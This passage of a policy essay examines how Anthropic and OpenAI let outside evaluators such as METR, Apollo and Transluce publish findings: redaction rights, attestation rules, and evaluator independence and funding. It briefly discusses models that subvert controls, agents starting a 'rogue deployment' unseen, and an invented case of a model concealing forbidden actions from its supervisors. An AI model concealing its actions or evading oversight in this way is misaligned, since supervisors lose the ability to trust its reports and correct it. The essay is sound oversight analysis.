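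In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It did not disclose what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the decision was fair. Even if Korbak's job was to talk to METR, he could have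 broken a rule about how to do it.

Whoever is right, the remaining employees have a reason to tell evaluators less. This is a serious problem because candid conversation is one of the main advantages of working on site. OpenAI did not cut METR off, and its November plans for embedded evaluation include METR, but engineers who meet evaluators this winter may well remember what happened to METR's last contact.

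A company could reduce the damage by writing down, before the evaluators arrive, which subjects staff may discuss freely, which channels they should use and who decides doubtful cases. It could also promise not to punish honest mistakes. If an employee reveals too much to an evaluator bound by confidentiality, the secret is still legally protected, and the company can ask the evaluator to delete the notes and stay away from competitors for longer.

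## Who decides what is published

Evaluators who have seen a company's secrets still have to tell the public what they concluded. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let them do so freely, but under the agreements that followed in October and November, both companies can remove information from the evaluators' reports. The evaluators' main protection is a right to disclose that something was removed.

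### The September pledges and the October talks

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei also gave embedded evaluators the job of reporting incidents and verifying that companies keep their safety commitments, so he must have expected some unwelcome findings.

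Neither phrase rules out redaction. A company can give up editorial control, meaning the power to decide what a report says and whether it is published, and still delete the name of a training method. Amodei's promise covered only key findings, so Anthropic could keep that promise while removing the evidence behind the findings.

OpenAI soon added its own conditions in principles it published on 22 September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Under these principles, assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A delay makes sense if publication would show attackers a vulnerability that the company can fix in a few days. There is less reason to delay a finding about how a company trained a model, since outsiders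 usually can't exploit it.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had asked for more in private, seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. The sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies support part of their account.

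Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its work, because evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. While a new evaluator is still getting to know its models, Anthropic reserves the right to review and approve the report. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It usually removes secret details, and it lets evaluators disclose large cuts.

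OpenAI's reply marks a real change. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything. The company said it used this power to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it had approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular. But the excerpts gave evaluators no right to publish a report that OpenAI had rejected.

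Anthropic's rule keeps that older arrangement for new evaluators, who need the company's approval to publish. They are the least able to resist it, because they have no record of past work to point to if they and Anthropic disagree. A newcomer may well misread a model's behaviour, and an error in a published report could mislead the public. Anthropic could deal with that without a right to approve the report, by correcting drafts and publishing a reply, as any company can with a journalist. If the rule applies to Faculty, the AI arm of Accenture and the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, Faculty needs Anthropic's approval to publish and METR does not.

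Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that some laboratories already use. It apparently lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, which would be a much wider right than either company announced in the following weeks.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). For METR and Goodfire at OpenAI, the last two columns of the table show the general practice OpenAI described to Reuters.

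| Evaluator and company | Scope | Duration | What the company may cut | What the evaluator may say about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Any non-public information, in the November report | That Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls in training, tests and internal use | Four months | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
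| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a later test of its monitors | One training run in the first phase | Secret details | That OpenAI made large cuts |
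| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | Publishes as the work progresses | Secret details | That OpenAI made large cuts |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR could publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. These accounts can both be true, because a company can have the right to redact parts of a report without the right to block its publication. But enough redactions can leave readers unable to judge the report's conclusions.

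OpenAI's agreements only let it "request" redactions, while Anthropic has the right to make them, but the difference may be small in practice. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists these requests as one of two "important restrictions" on Transluce's editorial control. It also describes an appeal process for disputes about them, which an evaluator would not need if it could simply refuse a request.

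The other, more serious restriction on Transluce is that it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will test at least one. Much of the case for embedded evaluation concerns internal deployment, where a model might do harm that no customer could observe. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its supervisors, it could not publish that finding while the model stayed internal.

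Transluce will, however, give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the managers whose work it assessed will know what those managers removed. Transluce will also publish which extra access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This could be as informative as the findings, because a company that repeatedly declines the same kind of request shows outsiders what to investigate.

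Unlike the other arrangements, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use what it finds to improve their models, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful to OpenAI, but it shouldn't count as a fourth check on the company's safety claims.

### What employees tell evaluators

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

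The rule sensibly guards against reports that are unfair to the company, since an engineer who makes a casual remark may be mistaken or know only part of a system. A formal attestation also puts the company on record. If OpenAI attests that it reviews every serious alert within a day and this turns out to be false, outsiders can hold it accountable for the statement.

How much the rule limits what Apollo can publish depends on what the employee says. If an engineer mentions that nobody reads the monitor's alerts at weekends, Apollo can ask for the records showing when staff opened each alert, and the remark needs no attestation if the records confirm it. But if the engineer says that a manager discouraged the team from investigating a strange result, there may be no record. OpenAI could decline to attest, and Apollo could then say only that it had asked for an attestation and not received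 one. The rule therefore most restricts findings about how people in the company make decisions, which remote tests are also least able to produce.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a second restriction. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

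The attestation rule is stricter than it looks because the evaluator has no access to Slack. Messages written at the time are good evidence of what staff knew and when, so an evaluator who could search them could often confirm a remark without the company's help. Without that access, more findings depend on whether OpenAI is willing to attest to them. An employee with an awkward concern also has to accept that the company will know about the conversation, and OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks earlier over how they handled information.

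OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic allowed a more open method in 2025. When METR asked to check the company's written answers with employees, Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR privately contact them and other employees to arrange one-to-one interviews. METR could publish that the one employee it managed to interview broadly agreed with the company. Under Apollo's terms, METR might have needed an attestation from OpenAI to publish this.

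### The agreements and the AI Evaluator Forum's standard

AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and its openness about both. It also gives evaluators a common way to disclose their terms, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum wants such conditions to become standard and eventually enforceable. Its September letter cites early adoption of AEF-1 by METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and sets out what the same principles require of embedded work.

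The letter asks for the release of evidence as well as findings, and for limits on the scope of non-disclosure agreements. Companies would have a limited time to make redactions, and could do so only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

The autumn agreements do best on openness about their own terms. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential to the pilot. Transluce published its terms before it started. The 2025 contracts made their own terms confidential, so readers would have known much less about them.

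They do worse on the grounds for redaction. "Any non-public information" covers everything a company has not published, including facts that would neither help a competitor nor endanger anyone. Transluce's terms are nearly as broad. Apollo's are narrower, because OpenAI may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, but a company can usually give another reason. If the new agreement defines confidential information as OpenAI's 2025 contracts did, that definition would cover nearly everything an evaluator learns, and OpenAI could find a permitted reason to cut almost any sentence.

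The time limit on publication delays is harder to check. OpenAI lists "publication and responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols, but Transluce's account of its own terms gives no number of days. Setting a number is feasible, since the EU Code of Practice caps publication delays at 30 business days in most cases for evaluators who test released models.

The Forum also wants evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards. Transluce must first take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if that is not enough, approach the committee directly. This is better than having nobody to appeal to, but the people whose decision Transluce disputes will hear the complaint first.

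Finally, the letter asks companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another. OpenAI has admitted four organisations but given them mostly different questions. Apollo and METR come closest to overlapping, since both will look for misaligned behaviour in training. If they studied the same training run and reached different conclusions, readers could learn more from the disagreement than from either report alone.

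### How redaction worked at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how redaction can work when the parties cooperate, and how its effect changes with the subject.

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic decided what to remove from its own report and asked METR to assess the cuts publicly. METR received both the complete and the redacted versions. It assessed the scope of the cuts, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

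METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the progress of some internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, which assured readers that the rest was intact. METR agreed that the redacted details would plausibly have helped competitors, and thought the public had lost little.

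Of the information Anthropic had removed, only the estimates of effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were material to METR's assessment. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in compute, and it described some of the differences between the two models. Readers could not check the estimate, but they knew that METR had relied on it.

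Anthropic also reviewed METR's own review before publication, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Both sides informally understood that the company was checking for leaks, not approving conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. METR could not publish the company's answers to its checklist of assumptions, but it could reveal that Anthropic had revised one of them, on whether training had put pressure on the model's reasoning. An evaluator can therefore often report that a company corrected an error without publishing the confidential document that contained it.

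A list of redactions would not reveal that a company had persuaded an evaluator in a meeting to soften a criticism. The change might be right, but readers would not know that it had happened. METR added a safeguard against this in 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It first assessed the version of 11 February and then a revised version that it received on 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, so that readers could judge whether new evidence justified each change. It did the same in May for its review of the section on automated research. METR also promised a further review if Anthropic's public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions.

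The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research pace was the first that METR published after the October announcement, and the redactions were much more extensive than before. Anthropic was now cutting METR's report as well as deciding what to leave out of its own, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the difference is probably due to what METR was assessing. It could assess sabotage risk largely from tests of a model's behaviour, but to measure how fast a company is improving its models, it needs figures on compute and training progress, which are the figures competitors would most like to see.

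METR used its right to disclose redactions as fully as it could. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table or other descriptions in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. In those cases, the right to disclose a redaction protects readers less, because they know something is missing but not what kind of information it is.

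### One finding under three sets of rules

An invented example shows how publication rules differ. Suppose a company finds that it can cut the cost of training a model by a fifth by rewarding it for writing short progress reports in a late stage of training, and keeps the method secret. An evaluator working inside the company then notices that the finished model sometimes leaves forbidden actions out of its reports to human supervisors. The model did this in 2 per cent of reports before the late stage and 14 per cent after it. When the company repeats the stage without the reward, the rate is 3 per cent. The evaluator concludes that the reward taught the model to conceal what it had done, and that the next model will learn the same habit unless the company changes the method.

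**Company approval.** Under rules like those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, the evaluator submits the draft and waits for written permission to publish. A responsible company might approve everything except the description of the reward. A less responsible one could require the report to attribute its omissions to "brevity", delay it until a newer model replaces the one evaluated, or refuse permission. If it refuses, the public can't tell whether an evaluation took place.

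Requiring company approval also distorts the published record as a whole, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose outside evaluators complete 100 evaluations, 30 of them find a serious problem, and companies block half of those 30 reports. Readers see 85 reports, 15 of which describe a serious problem, and will conclude that evaluators find one about 18 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

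Terms like Apollo's limit what the company can redact and let the evaluator disclose the cuts. The evaluator can publish the behaviour and the 14 per cent figure. It can also report that a late stage of training caused the problem, that the company removed the description of the cause, and that the evaluator's confidence depends on an experiment readers can't see.

Customers could act on this at once by comparing the model's reports with independent logs of its actions. Other developers could test their own models for the same behavior, but would not know that a reward for short reports might produce it. Scientists could not check whether the evaluator had identified the right cause. For example, the late stage might also have introduced harder tasks, and the company removed the experiment that rules this out.

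The 2 per cent figure would be the hardest to negotiate. The company might say that competitors could use the before-and-after comparison to work out when it introduced the new method. The evaluator would reply that without the comparison, readers can't tell that training made the model worse. If the company may cut any non-public information, it can remove the figure without answering that objection. Under the Forum's narrower grounds, it would have to explain how a rate of omission threatens a critical interest, which would be difficult.

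If the evaluator has full control, it can publish everything, including the reward. Every developer that uses a similar method can then check for the same fault, and researchers can try to reproduce it. But competitors also learn how to cut training costs by a fifth, and the company can't make the method secret again. The evaluator might decide that the warning justifies this loss, but it is poorly placed to estimate what the secret was worth to the company.

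More importantly, a company that expects evaluators to publish whatever they judge important has a strong reason not to show them its scoring rules in the first place. Without those rules, the evaluator would have found the 14 per cent but not its cause, so the public could end up knowing less than under limited redaction. This objection is strong while access depends on the company's consent, but a legal right to see the documents, like the one Illinois gives its auditors, would weaken it. Even the Forum's letter, which calls for "full editorial control", lets companies redact on narrow grounds.

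Limited redaction gives the best result for this finding if the company removes the reward and little else, and somebody outside its management reads the full version. Transluce's arrangement with the Safety and Security Committee provides such a reader, at least for Transluce's own report. Anthropic refused to give METR's unredacted report to a House of Commons committee.

OpenAI's September principles could also make redacted reports more useful. Under them, a safety claim is a specific assertion that evidence can test, and it should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. If the company in the example had claimed publicly that its model reports forbidden actions at least 95 per cent of the time, the evaluator could state that the claim was false without revealing any training method, and readers would know exactly what that meant.

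### Whether evaluators should have accepted the terms

Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz. Other critics focused on the gap between these terms and Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Von Arx told NPR that an ordinary employee does not need approval to discuss work with a colleague. She values interviews because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

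Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has fallen short of the promise, but he welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible, the investigations are valuable and OpenAI acted voluntarily. He hopes the company will follow the pilot with something stronger. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the company is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

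The evaluators had a reasonable case for signing. If they had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what happens during its training runs. METR will be able to set its own priorities within the largest such run to date. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although they have not settled the details.

Weak first terms risk becoming standard. OpenAI can point out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, and four respected organisations have now accepted its rules on attestation and approved employees. The next company to admit evaluators will probably start negotiations from those rules. Many people will also hear that independent experts examined OpenAI's models but will not read about the limits on what those experts could say.

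The right to disclose limits reduces this danger more than any other term in the agreements. An evaluator who can report every declined request and missing attestation gives later evaluators evidence to bargain with. Without that right, an evaluator under the same restrictions would lend the company credibility and get little in return. The November terms therefore seem worth accepting for short pilots, but much less so as permanent rules. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the hardest term to defend for longer work, because readers can't take into account a finding that the evaluator may not mention.

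### What the first reports could reveal

Transluce's staff start in early December 2026 and should finish their six weeks in January. Apollo's first report will cover the incentives that training created. The second will cover safety tests, internal use of the models and whether anyone would detect subversion. Both reports will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

A favourable report is weak evidence that the publication terms work, since a company has no motive to suppress good news. A better test is a finding that embarrasses the company and depends on something it considers secret. The terms pass if that finding appears with its main figures intact and a clear account of what is missing. If several long evaluations produce only mild criticism, readers won't know whether the companies are safe or the evaluators were constrained.

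Each report should therefore give the date on which the company received the first draft, the reason for each cut, and how many attestations the evaluator requested and how many it received. Publishing the first and final versions of the conclusions, as METR did in its spring reviews, would also show whether they were softened after the company saw them. Repeated reports would help more than single ones, because readers could see whether a company cut more as its models became more dangerous. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of particular models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

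Evaluators could also test whether a company removes bad news more often than good. METR's November table already separates the important evidence METR could discuss from the evidence it could not. Another column could show whether each item, taken alone, made the evaluators more or less worried. Suppose there are 20 items, ten worrying and ten reassuring, and the company removes 12. If it ignored which way the evidence pointed, it would remove about six worrying items, and would remove nine or more only about 1 per cent of the time.

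A skewed result would not prove bad faith, because the figures that show how fast a company is advancing can be both its most valuable secrets and its most worrying evidence. Much of the redacted evidence in November was also ambiguous, so METR's staff might struggle to sort every item into one of two groups. But the company would have to explain the skew, and someone with access to the unredacted report could check the explanation.

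## What makes an evaluator trusted, and by whom

Readers of METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic had to decide whether to take METR's word for its conclusions. Their decision depended on what they knew about METR, such as how skilled its staff were and who paid them. Companies and governments make a similar judgement before they work with an evaluator, but with different concerns.

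### What each audience looks for

A trustworthy evaluator is competent enough to find a danger if there is one, and independent enough to have little to gain or lose from the result. It also protects what it learns, and is candid about unwelcome findings and its own mistakes. Companies, governments and the public all want these qualities but define them differently.

| | Company's concern | Government's concern | Public's concern |
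|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Will it understand our systems and avoid false alarms? | Does it know the threats, including classified ones? | Would it notice a serious danger? |
| Independence | Does it have ties to a competitor? | Does it have ties to a foreign state or a political cause? | Does it rely on the company for money, jobs or access? |
| Security | Will our secrets leak? | Could a hostile state steal the model through it? | Will it protect users' data? |
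| Candour | Will it tell us first, so that we can fix the fault? | Will it tell us what it can't publish? | Will it publish bad news? |

A company learns to trust an evaluator by working with it for years without a leak. To outsiders, the same history can look like capture, because they cannot tell whether the evaluator has been protecting trade secrets or hiding dangers. Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models has the opposite problem. Rivals have a strong motive to find faults, but no company would trust them with its training records.

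Competence also conflicts with independence, because many of the people who best understand frontier models learned about them at a frontier company. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials defend the resulting ties by arguing that the research community has always been small and that former laboratory staff are well suited to judging what models can do. That is a good reason to let former staff work as evaluators, but readers of an evaluation still need to know where the evaluators used to work.

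### METR's donors and personal ties

METR does not take money from frontier companies, so none of them can cut its budget after a harsh report. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is about fourteen times the $5 million that METR (2025) had said each of its main lines of work could use in 2026. METR could now afford a dispute with a developer, though it would still lose access to that developer's models.

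Donations also raise questions about evaluators' independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum and their backers, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. He also objects that AEF-1, the Forum's standard, does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

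A donor with shares in Anthropic has less influence over an evaluator than Anthropic would have as a paying client. The donor doesn't choose what the evaluator examines or see the draft, and may be giving because they worry about the company. Still, readers can't take the donor's shares into account if they don't know about them. Evaluators could mostly resolve this problem by naming their large donors and asking them to declare any holdings in frontier companies.

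METR's personal ties are closer. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that a board member's spouse was investigating the company, but he and the foundation may already have been discussing the appointment. The marriage would still be a conflict of interest in METR's next assessments of OpenAI, though the investigator could stand aside from those.

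People also move between METR and the companies. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and an economist who had left OpenAI for METR worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the economist's recent employment, because the standard covers only staff who work for the developer while evaluating it. The journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Such a rule requires only disclosure, so evaluators could adopt it without losing skilled staff.

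In the most serious case, one of the evaluators on METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The AEF-1 checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate but not very informative. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the standard required. METR's conflict-of-interest policy has staff imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Many outsiders would have less trust in this one, because a frontier company can pay far more than a nonprofit. METR should have taken the person off the assessment when the talks began.

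METR's published findings do not suggest that it has gone easy on companies. It told Anthropic that a staff survey proved little, and it contradicted the impression that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. METR also studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). An evaluator hoping for jobs at those companies would probably not have volunteered that conclusion. But METR has also repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from particular models was low, and readers can't tell which of those judgements a less friendly evaluator would have disputed.

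### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has much closer commercial ties to the company it examines. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Either company's share, averaging at least $200 million a year, would far exceed METR's budget. Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

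Anthropic pays its independent evaluator directly and concedes that this isn't ideal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. The company also said there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, which gives outsiders a promise to hold the company to if a pooled fund appears.

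Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. Under a partnership announced in December 2025, Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic said the two companies would also jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design products based on Claude. Accenture is now Anthropic's largest user of Claude Code, its programming tool. If Faculty reported that Claude deceives its users, it would undermine a product that thousands of its colleagues are selling. The AI Evaluator Forum says that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies, and Accenture does not meet that condition.

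Accenture can reply that it is too big to need Anthropic's money. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $200 million a year, that would be only about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. It also has a similar partnership with OpenAI, which makes it less dependent on either developer. A small evaluator with one large client would have much more to lose.

The collapse of the energy company Enron shows why an evaluator's size is weak protection against conflicts of interest. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Enron's fees made up less than 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the partners who handled the account. The same could happen at Accenture if the managers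 who oversee Faculty's evaluators also have sales targets for Claude. Accenture could reduce this risk by separating the two businesses' management and pay and publishing how it does so.

Anthropic would find it hard to avoid such ties by hiring another large firm. It lists Deloitte and PwC, two of the biggest accounting firms, alongside Accenture in its network of partners that help businesses adopt Claude.

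Despite these conflicts, Accenture gives Anthropic capacity that the nonprofits lack. It can hire quickly, has long experience of handling clients' confidential data, and knows how large organisations use AI. Its conflicts do limited harm when it tests a released model's safeguards, because other evaluators can repeat the tests and catch a lenient report. They matter more for judgements that depend on secret evidence, which Anthropic would do better to give to METR.

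### Goodfire as an acquisition target

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

Refusing $5 billion from OpenAI is evidence that Goodfire's owners care about something besides selling the company. But if they saw even a 5 per cent chance of another such offer, that chance would be worth $250 million to them, probably far more than any evaluation contract. They would then have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and to show how useful their tools are. A public quarrel would put off a buyer, but harsh findings about OpenAI's models might not, because they could make the tools more attractive.

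Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still holds the stake, one of OpenAI's main competitors owns part of a firm that analyses OpenAI's training runs. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman also notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over the firm. OpenAI may have accepted the risk because few other organisations have Goodfire's skills in analysing models' internals.

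Under American heart associations' rules, an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss a treatment guideline but may not vote on the recommendations affected. Goodfire could likewise analyse a model and publish its methods while another evaluator decided what the results meant for safety. This arrangement suits Goodfire's current work for OpenAI's own researchers. If OpenAI wants to present Goodfire as a check on its safety claims, the two companies should at least promise not to discuss a sale during the work or for a year afterwards.

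### What standing with authorities consists of

Journalists and companies often describe an evaluator as respected by governments, but this can mean several things.

- *Formal agreements.* An agency agrees to work with the evaluator. METR belongs to a NIST consortium on AI safety and to California's cybersecurity task force, is partnering with UK AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. This suggests that officials find its work useful, but they may never have checked its accuracy.
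- *Security clearance.* Officials investigate whether they can trust a person with classified information. They don't test whether that person can evaluate a model. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, which excludes many AI specialists.
- *Accreditation.* A recognised body checks that an organisation is competent and impartial at a particular kind of work, and goes on checking. No established accreditation exists yet for evaluating frontier models.
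- *Legal qualification.* An evaluator meets the conditions in a statute or code, such as the Illinois rule that an auditor may have no financial interest in the developer.
- *Informal favour.* Officials like an evaluator, invite it to meetings and recommend it to companies.

Informal favour currently matters most in Washington, because the other routes to trust barely exist for frontier AI. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies. Critics also object to the ties that METR and others have to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe.

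The two complaints imply opposite biases. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to play down a danger, while someone who already expects a catastrophe may be too ready to see signs of one. An evaluator could have both biases, and they would not reliably cancel out. Bak-Coleman, who criticises the industry from outside, also objects to effective altruist money, so the worry isn't confined to the administration. The best protection against a shared outlook is to have evaluators with different outlooks examine the same evidence. So far, METR has repeatedly found low risk, which gives little support to the idea that its views make it see danger everywhere.

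The administration could settle the matter by stating what it wants from an evaluator, but a White House official told Axios that the top companies needed to agree among themselves. One former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a famous games programmer. Carmack has founded an AI company, however, and his skill as a programmer is not evidence that he could detect a deceptive model.

An evaluator that one government trusts may worry another. Suppose that Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients, became the main tester of frontier models. It knows how to handle classified work, and US agencies would be comfortable with it. But European officials might reasonably suspect that it would report a flaw to American intelligence first and to them much later, if at all. They would also remember that Edward Snowden was working for Booz Allen when he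 leaked secrets about American surveillance in 2013, which shows that a security clearance doesn't guarantee against leaks.

METR is partly protected from this problem because it has agreements with American, British and European bodies and doesn't depend on any one of them. It could lose that protection if the US government demanded that American evaluators withhold their findings from foreign governments, just as it briefly kept new models from UK AISI.

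### What the White House Accord asks

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use.
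2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer helps evaluators by giving them an audience beyond the managers whose work they have criticised. Otherwise, the accord requires little of them. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an evaluator, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but Desai is right that the accord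 leaves these points undefined.

METR, Accenture and Goodfire could all count as independent under the accord, and so might a firm that helped design the controls it assesses. An evaluator could also agree to examine only the controls that work well. Desai warns that customers might mistake such limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system.

Trump called the accord morally binding, though it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. If they use those meetings to decide which evaluators count as independent, the companies under evaluation will have set the criteria for who can evaluate them.

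### Who should pay

An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who can stop its income. A company that pays its evaluator directly can end the contract after an unwelcome report. Koivula and Tlaie want the leading companies to pay into a common fund instead, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about as much as large American companies pay their financial auditors.

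Good evidence for such a system comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when true emissions were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

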